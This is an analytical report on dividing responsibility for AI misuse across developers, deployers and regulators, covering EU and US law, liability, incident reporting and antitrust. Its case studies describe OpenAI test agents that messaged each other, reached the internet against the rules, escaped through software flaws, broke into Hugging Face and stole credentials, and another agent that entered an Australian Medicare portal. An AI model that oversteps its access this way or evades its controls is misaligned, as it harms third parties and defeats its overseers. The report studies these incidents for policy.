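OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which no single company saw the whole operation. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

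OpenAI had seen the plan and the report, but the posts it later found online did not seem to come from its models. The user also described a wider effort that used locally run copies of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The developers of those models would normally receive no traffic from such copies. Social media companies could see the accounts and posts but had no access to the plan. By the user's own count, they removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days.

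OpenAI could connect these pieces because the user came back for help with editing. If the user had written the report elsewhere, OpenAI would have seen only a refused request and no sign that the campaign had started. The campaign seems to have achieved little. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. Most of the operational details come from the user's messages, and OpenAI's evidence of the campaign's reach was probably incomplete.

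The case supports the earlier point that one alert company can expose an operation that spans several services. It also shows that one company's refusal achieves little when the user can turn to other models. Published misuse reports probably underrepresent the most careful offenders. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, noting that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that sophisticated attackers may choose others to avoid its monitoring.

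### The division of duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its work. A firm that builds another company's model into a product and sells it is therefore the provider of that product, and the Act calls it a "downstream provider". High-risk systems are either systems that the Act lists by use, such as certain hiring systems, or certain safety components of regulated products.

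| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation for authorities, tell downstream providers about capabilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of training data | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, and evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Same dates |
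| Company that modifies a general-purpose model | Document its changes and new training data, if the change used more than a third of the original training compute | Same dates |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Meet the Act's safety requirements and show that the system conforms to them | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, assign competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs and report dangers | Same dates as for the provider |
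| Company that rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system so that it is high-risk | Take over the duties of a high-risk provider | Same dates as for other high-risk providers |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. Without it, most high-risk duties would have begun that August. The *Article 26* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for deployers.

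Information should flow in both directions under these rules. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to give downstream providers enough information to understand a model and meet their own obligations. The Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that finds a serious incident to tell the system's provider first, then the distributor or importer and the authorities. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system is dangerous, it must suspend that use. A deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

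These duties protect third parties only when the use counts as high-risk. Maintaining booking software probably does not, so the logistics firm would have no duty under Article 26 to tell the developer about the break-in. Whether a use is high-risk depends on the system's intended purpose, but the harm an agent can do also depends on its skills and permissions.

When a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and allowing targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives cautious providers a reason to include that restriction in their terms.

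The threshold for treating a modified model as new is also generous. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose systemic risk. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, another company could use up to 10²⁵ to modify it without becoming the provider of a new model. Removing a model's trained refusals can take a tiny fraction of that, so compute is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. The Commission chose a high threshold to spare most companies that fine-tune models from the full set of duties. Its guidelines do not bind the courts.

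In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidance on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on what counts as a substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. Downstream providers that think a model provider has broken the rules can already use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must identify themselves, and although the Commission handles complaints confidentially, a small company that depends on one developer may still hesitate to complain about it.

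California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but no comparable duties on deployers. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models before release. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

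With so few companies to supervise, the state can more easily tell which ones have failed to comply. A duty on developers also makes sense for dangerous capabilities, which they can test before anyone else has the model. It works less well for a break-in by a customer's agent, which the developer may never hear about. The EU's rules cover more of the chain, but they are harder to apply, and most of the downstream duties have not taken effect yet.

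### Models that nobody can recall

Responsibility and monitoring are hardest to divide for open-weight models. Someone who downloads one can be both intermediary and deployer, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copy. Some monitoring is still possible because many customers use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor accounts and traffic. But a customer banned by one host can switch to another or run the model privately, so hosts are more likely to stop casual misuse than determined misuse.

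The EU exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that do must also track and report serious incidents. They can do this for privately run copies only if a user, victim or researcher tells them what happened.

The best argument for publishing weights is that more people can inspect the model and use it to defend their own systems. A closed model's developer chooses who may examine it and for how long. Irregular, for example, usually gets a few days. Anyone can study a published model's internal workings for months and report what they find without the developer's permission. Suppose each researcher independently has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. Ten approved evaluators would together have a 9.6 percent chance of finding it, and 500 outsiders would have a 99.3 percent chance. A hospital can also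 use a published model to check its own software without sending confidential data to another company, and it can keep using the model if the developer goes out of business.

How much the inspectors help depends on whether users want the flaw repaired. Users will want a corrected version of a model that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, but people who use a model to write malware will keep the old copy. The comparison with open-source software, where many readers find bugs and users install the fixes, therefore holds for flaws that hurt the user but not for abilities that help the user hurt someone else.

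Wide access helps against such abilities mainly by letting defenders repair their own systems before an attack. Closed models can give defenders a head start of some months, because open-weight models lag behind them in cyber skills. But only defenders who can get and afford access benefit from that head start, and attackers may get access too.

### Contracts, identity checks, reports and liability

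Companies can close some of these gaps by contract. Once the EU's high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, including any general-purpose model. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a provider may be unable to identify all its upstream suppliers, let alone sign contracts with them. It recommends that information flow through direct contracts, with some material made public, some exchanged confidentially, and the most sensitive disclosed only to regulators.

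That is practical, but every link must then pass a warning on. If each of three links does so 80 percent of the time, the warning reaches the far end only 51 percent of the time. Contracts also cannot bind people who download an open-weight model anonymously, and they cannot help a third party such as the parts supplier, which has no contract with anyone in the chain.

Customer identification would make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from Anthropic's models, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that peak, each account averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day, which might not stand out for a business customer. If identity checks stopped 90 percent of fraudulent applications, opening 3,500 accounts would take about 35,000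 attempts, which would be expensive and easy to notice.

Identity checks do much less against stolen access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access keys for AI services from its software vendors and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a real customer, so checking that customer's identity would not have exposed the criminals. Detecting the misuse would have required the customer to notice strange use of its account or the developer to notice strange requests. The vendors were best placed to discover the theft. Identity checks also reduce ordinary users' privacy, which is easier to justify for advanced hacking tools than for a general chatbot.

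Reporting between developers and deployers would address this kind of case more directly. A deployer's report may be the developer's first evidence of a fault that affects thousands of other customers, and a developer's warning can reach deployers before they suffer the same harm. But both have reasons to keep quiet, because reporting may expose a deployer to blame, and a developer's warning may reveal trade secrets or alert attackers to a weakness. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, which leaves much of the choice to Anthropic.

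Liability could give companies a reason to report and to take care. Scholars of law and economics often recommend placing liability on the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, but that party differs from one harm to the next.

| Harm | Cheap precaution | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misuses a password it did not need | Remove the password | Deployer |
| One fraudster works through many accounts | Compare the accounts | Intermediary, or a developer that sells directly |
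| A model misbehaves in a way that tests could reveal | Test and retrain it before release | Developer |

The EU's ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material follows this logic, making each party responsible for the part it controls. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from marketing systems made to generate such material, or systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate it. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to generate such material. The provisions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

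Broader liability rules are still developing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to makers of defective software and components. It also describes *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of how far existing law can hold a company accountable for its models and agents. The paper argues that owning a deployed system should not automatically make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

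Holding only one party liable fails when several parties need to take precautions. With the earlier numbers, if the developer had to pay for the whole harm, it would take its own precaution but the intermediary and deployer would take none, so the expected harm would fall only from 90 to 66. Suppose instead that a company pays for the whole harm only if it skipped its own precaution. If the other two took theirs, a company that skipped its own would save 10 but face an expected bill of 42, so all three would take precautions and the expected harm would fall to 18. The court would then need to know which companies took precautions, which makes test records and logs as important as the liability rule. Six months of logs may not be enough if a harm is discovered late.

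Liability also works badly against a deployer that cannot pay or that nobody can identify, as with many users of open-weight models. The developer could pay, but it can prevent the harm only before release. If it had to pay for every later misuse, it might withhold models that would do more good than harm, because researchers and defenders would receive much of the benefit. The law could reduce that problem by holding the developer liable only for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed before release, but victims of other misuse would often have nobody to sue.

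## How incidents that cross company boundaries are found, reported and handled

Someone has to work out what happened before a victim can sue or a company can repair the fault. That is hard when the cause lies in one organisation and the damage in another. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into Hugging Face and into an Australian government health portal. Both incidents left detailed records of who knew what, when they knew it, and whom they told.

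### Five steps that need outside help

| Step | What it involves | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing that something harmful or unauthorised is happening | The developer or deployer, which can see what the model did, or the victim, which can see the damage |
| Attribution | Tracing the event to a model, an account and an operator | Both of them, and any intermediary along the trail |
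| Containment | Stopping the model and closing the way in | Whoever runs the model, whoever runs the damaged system, and the makers of any faulty software |
| Notification | Warning those at risk and telling the authorities | Someone who knows whom to contact at the victim |
| Learning | Changing practice so that the event does not recur | Outside investigators, and other companies with similar systems |

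The steps in responding to an incident can happen in different orders. A victim can cut off an attacker without knowing who it is, but the attacker may then move on to another target. A developer can also warn others before it has finished investigating.

When there are more developers, it is harder to trace an incident to its source but easier to learn from it. A victim that sees only an unknown AI agent has to consider every company's models, including open-weight models that anyone might be running. But once one developer explains what went wrong, all the others can search their own records for the same fault.

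### Direct links or a hub

These parties need to be able to warn one another. As with developers' incident reports, a shared hub reduces the number of links required. Connecting n parties directly takes n(n − 1)/2 links, while connecting them through a hub takes n. For example, six developers, five cloud companies, four outside evaluators and five public bodies would need 190 direct links or 20 links to a hub. The hub mainly reduces upkeep, because each party has to keep one contact up to date instead of nineteen.

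The hub's weakness is that every warning depends on it. Suppose the hub is out of action 5 percent of the time, and each direct link fails 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, a warning reaches about 18 of the 19 other parties under either arrangement, but a hub outage keeps it from all 19, while a failed direct link keeps it from only one.

| | Everyone gets the warning | Nobody gets the warning |
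|---|---|---|
| Through the hub | 95% | 5% |
| Through direct links | 38% | Almost never |

The hub is better when every party has to fix a software flaw (a weakest-link task), while direct links are better when one alert party is enough. A second, independent hub would bring the number of links to 40 and cut the chance that nobody hears to 0.25 percent.

A hub can also be slow, and it collects secrets that attackers would like to steal and members may hesitate to share. A more basic limit is that most victims would not be members, since an agent can break into any organisation with a server. A hub for the AI industry would therefore also need a way to reach organisations outside it, probably through national cybersecurity agencies.

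### The Hugging Face intrusion

The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Dates are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew | What they did, and whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules | The heads of incident response still did not know about the messages in early July |
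| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced a suspicious network scan to a test of hacking skill | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software | It rebuilt the service, told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw, and resumed testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder; OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible | Hugging Face cut off the intruder |
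| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model | It told the public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the disclosure, but not of its own part | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert revealed strange activity inside OpenAI, with no visible link to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
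| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among its agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two compared evidence |
| 21 July | Both companies knew the source | OpenAI told the public |

The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but neither knew what to ask. They made the connection three days later, almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI's report does not date that finding, so Hugging Face might have been able to identify the source sooner.

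Like a hub, Hugging Face's public post reached every developer at once, so Hugging Face didn't have to guess which one to call. The drawback was that the attackers would have read it too if they had been people.

Most of the delay occurred inside OpenAI. Eight weeks passed between the first observations in May and the match on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that the company missed or did not act on. A better channel between companies could not have carried the warning, because OpenAI's staff had not passed it to their incident responders. Telling JFrog about the flaw was the right step, but two days later the agents escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw.

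OpenAI was also still containing the incident after it had been attributed. It had shut down the runs it knew of from that family of research models by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and closed one more version on 29 July. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could take these steps.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder using leading AI models hosted by their developers. The safeguards on those models blocked its requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face saw another benefit in running the model locally, which was that the stolen credentials in the records never left its own systems.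 Having several developers to choose from helped, as did having a model that no outside company could switch off. Developers could prevent some of these blocked requests by approving known defenders in advance.

The companies and their investigators published an unusual amount for others to learn from. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face released a minute-by-minute reconstruction on 27 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That window leaves out the missed warnings and the days in which OpenAI worked out its own role, so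 the account of those periods rests largely on OpenAI. Much of that account is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, but an outside investigator might have found more.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, where it found the break-ins that had happened during Irregular's tests. It also prompted OpenAI to review its earlier training and testing, where it found the Australian case.

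### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent working on an internal research task about medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the Australian public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia. It copied unpublished files, but neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

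| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and neither OpenAI nor the government notices |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in their daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
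| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have all heard |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI notified the Australian government 83 days after the break-in, counting both dates in Australian time. It took 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to email the government, which then took five days to inform its own cybersecurity agency. The dates Albanese gave, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart because the first is in UTC and the second in Australian time.

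OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time, the flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it. Checking first prevents false alarms, but a developer can send a short warning at once and a full account later. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

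The inbox was a small example of a hub's weakness. It gave outsiders one address for every security problem at the agency, but staff checked it only once a day, and OpenAI's email about the breach waited almost 36 hours. Bot Mutiny also cites Guardian reporting that Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. OpenAI had other ways to tell the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and reportedly did not mention the breach.

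Detection was the larger failure, and the Australian government shared in it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had detected nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own accounts of detection to an Australian parliamentary committee in October. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that the company now watches models in real time during tests. He said this had enabled it to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Anthropic said that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar case on Australian sites.

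### Exchanging plans before an incident

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that gaps like these are structural. Developers' safety policies set out how each company will test its models and when it will withhold one, but say little about what companies should do together when prevention fails. Mengesha's explanation is that joint readiness benefits everyone, while the burden falls on whoever pays for standby staff or agrees to slow down.

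A larger group gains more when a member is ready to trace incidents across companies, but no member has more reason to pay for that readiness. Suppose a developer can keep a tracing team ready at a cost of 10, which would save ten parties, including itself, 3 each. The group would save 30, but the developer does not hire the team because its own saving of 3 is less than the cost. With twenty parties, the group would save 60 and the developer would still save only 3.

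Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies tell one another in advance how they would respond to an incident. Each would file "if-then" plans stating what would trigger a response, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would keep the plans in a Scenario Response Registry, look for gaps and conflicts between them, and run exercises. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. A company with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

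The proposal borrows from public health and nuclear safety. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear accidents. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed less when they did not know where the threshold for disaster lay. These experiments support the proposal only indirectly, because exchanging plans would reduce uncertainty about what others will do rather than about where the threshold lies.

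The two cases allow a rough test. Below are three plans that companies could have filed, with the dates they would have taken effect.

| Plan | Would have applied from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| If agents take control of an internal system, stop similar tests until we know how they did it | 5 July | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| If a company reports an attack by an unknown AI agent, search our records for that company's name | 16 July | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
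| If our agent breaks into a government system, tell that country's cybersecurity agency within three days | 12 August, with notice by 15 August | OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September |

The first plan would have done the most good, since it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But it concerns one company's internal decisions, so OpenAI could have adopted it without any exchange with others. Filing it with others would mainly have made it harder for OpenAI to set aside. The second plan is the kind of joint response Mengesha has in mind. It could have saved up to four days, which would not have protected Hugging Face but might have stopped the agents' further attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The third would have brought the Medicare warning forward by 26 days, but OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to find the break-in.

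All three plans benefit from hindsight. OpenAI reports that its agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and a panel choosing scenarios in early 2026 might not have thought of it either. Mengesha accepts that the library could contain the wrong scenarios, and that companies could file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Broad triggers, such as any unauthorised access to someone else's system, would depend less on foresight than detailed scenarios. Exercises would help with the second problem. A test message to Services Australia's inbox, for example, could have revealed how long an urgent warning might wait there.

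The cost argument does not fully explain what went wrong, because OpenAI had a strong interest of its own in stopping agents that were attacking its internal systems, yet its staff let the tests continue. OpenAI's remedy, which sets triggers for escalation and names people who can order a halt, is close to an internal version of Mengesha's idea. Rivals that wanted to exchange such plans would also need to know that competition law allowed it.

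### What the reporting laws require

Laws can replace some of this voluntary exchange with a duty to report. The main laws differ more in their reporting deadlines than in the kinds of harm they cover.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority |
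| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same events | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
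| EU code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The same |

The Hugging Face intrusion did not kill or injure anyone, so it could count as an incident under California's law only through the provision on deception. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company and whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The same questions would arise under New York's law. The EU code fits better because this was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research before release, and an unreleased research model did most of the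 damage. The code would more clearly cover the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The Medicare break-in probably falls outside all four rules because it exposed aggregate statistics and file names, harmed nobody physically, and happened outside the EU and the United States. The dates below show when each deadline would have fallen if the rules had applied, counting from the day OpenAI is known to have had the facts.

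| | Hugging Face, known on 20 July | Medicare, known by 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU code, 5 days | 25 July | 17 August |
| OpenAI's actual notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September |

In the first case, OpenAI told the victim sooner than any of these rules would have required it to tell a regulator. In the second, even the slowest deadline would have required a report two weeks before the email. But that report would have gone to a regulator in California, New York or the EU, and none of these rules requires the developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. Services Australia would have had to rely on a foreign regulator to pass the information on.

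All the deadlines also start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that searches its records less thoroughly has less to report. More than half of the Medicare delay came before the developer learned of the incident. A duty to monitor agents that can reach outside systems, and to keep the records long enough to search them, would address this part of the delay, which a shorter deadline cannot reduce.

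A wider reporting trigger would cover near misses such as the events of 5 July, which were the best available warning of the attack that followed. But it could also send the regulator more reports than it could handle. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, so a rule that applied to one run in a million would produce thousands of reports from a single company. A trigger based on unauthorised access to anyone else's system would cover both 2026 break-ins and leave out most odd behaviour inside a developer's own tests.

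Penalties also matter, because a company that doesn't report an incident may never be asked about it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. If the state had a 5 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine would be at most $50,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The embarrassment of being found out may deter such a company more than the fine.

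Australia plans to go further. Companies there still decide whether to disclose incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes, though OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to do so. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that they include mandatory incident reports within fixed deadlines and a possible new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The government has not yet said how long companies will have to report or exactly which events will count. Legislation is due in 2027.

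Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of Australian news coverage. This would make reporting less risky, which matters when discovery is unlikely. HeadTopics also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

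Incidents that cross between the United States and China need a different reporting route because companies in one country have little reason to report to the other's government. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If each country had ten parties and a national hub, a single link between the hubs could replace the 100 connections needed to link every party to every foreign counterpart. A company's warning would then have to pass through both governments before reaching a company in the other country. Either government could withhold the warning, and would be most tempted to do so during a dispute, when a misunderstood incident would also be most dangerous.

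## What competition law allows developers to coordinate

Rival developers have to talk to share warnings, use common tests or keep a common pace, and some of these steps also require them to make promises to each other. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits both. It is meant to make companies decide separately what to sell, when and at what price, because this usually gives customers better and cheaper products. A law that keeps many developers in the market can therefore also stop them from acting together when that would be safer.

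A US developer can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but it takes on legal risk if it agrees with a rival that both will slow down. The two could not easily avoid this problem by merging. If two of three equally sized developers merged, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would rise from 3,333 to 5,556, far above the limits in the US merger guidelines.

### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

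Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main tests that courts use. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal "per se", or in themselves. A plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and a good motive is no defence. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which means weighing their benefits to competition against their harms to it.

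Safety is hard to count in that weighing because it is not a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended an agreement not to bid against each other on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint slowdown by pointing to the dangers of racing.

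Losing such a case is expensive. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and customers can all sue, and customers can collect three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal agreement made the service worth 10 percent less for three months. The subscribers' loss would be 10 million × $2 × 3 months = $60 million, and the developers would owe three times that, or $180 million.

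### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Two US measures reduce the antitrust risk of some kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out a joint research contract. If the companies also notify the agencies, they can limit damages to actual losses, which would be $60 million in the example above.

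| Agreement | Likely test | 2014 statement | 1993 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers share information about threats | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Covers technical cyber threats | Covers exchanges of research information under a contract |
| Developers write and run common tests | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Does not address it | Probably covers it |
| Developers promise not to release a model above a set level of danger | Uncertain | Does not address it | Covers a standards body's work on the threshold, but probably not the promise |
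| Developers jointly limit the pace of development | Probably illegal per se | Does not address it | Excludes it |

The 2014 statement covers technical details such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it but, as Mondaq notes, not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. A warning about the agents that attacked Hugging Face would fit that exemption, because they targeted another company's computer systems. A warning about a model that hides its abilities from testers might fall outside the exemption but would probably still be lawful under the rule of reason, especially if it did not reveal when the developer planned to release the model.

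Felstead thinks joint work on safety tests would probably fall under the 1993 Act. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models, but only those already public. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, though it would also show each company how far the other had progressed. The Act protects companies "making or performing a contract", so an informal exchange between two research teams may fall outside it.

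A release threshold is harder to classify. Developers might agree that nobody will release a model that can break into a well-defended network until it has certain safeguards. The 1993 Act protects a standards organisation while it develops such a threshold. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or provides a product, such as a promise to withhold a model. The threshold is easier to defend if an independent body publishes it and each developer decides alone whether to follow it. However, a voluntary threshold protects the public less, because the least careful developer can ignore it.

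A joint limit on the pace of development carries the most legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat it as a restriction of output, and that a safety justification would be unlikely to save it if the court found that restricting output was its sole purpose. The firm suggests that a court would take a very different view of an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. Such an agreement would be legally safer, but it would not reduce any developer's reward for finishing first.

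The form of a pause also matters. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | Considerable |
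| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if any of them fails | Still a risk, but an independent auditor and objective tests could support an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation requires it | None, because obeying the requirement does not violate antitrust law |

The number of developers matters too. Guidelines that the two agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024 set out "safety zones" for collaborations that left enough competition outside. One zone required the partners to hold no more than 20 percent of the market together, so in a market of equal-sized companies, two could qualify only if there were at least ten. Another, for research, required at least three independent rival efforts. With six developers, three could have worked together under that rule, but all six could not. A pacing agreement needs to include every capable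 developer, because any left outside could overtake those inside. Adding developers therefore makes the agreement more effective but harder to defend in court.

### The same agreements in the European Union

EU law reaches similar results through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. A joint limit on the pace of AI development comes close to that wording. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission does not need to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough.

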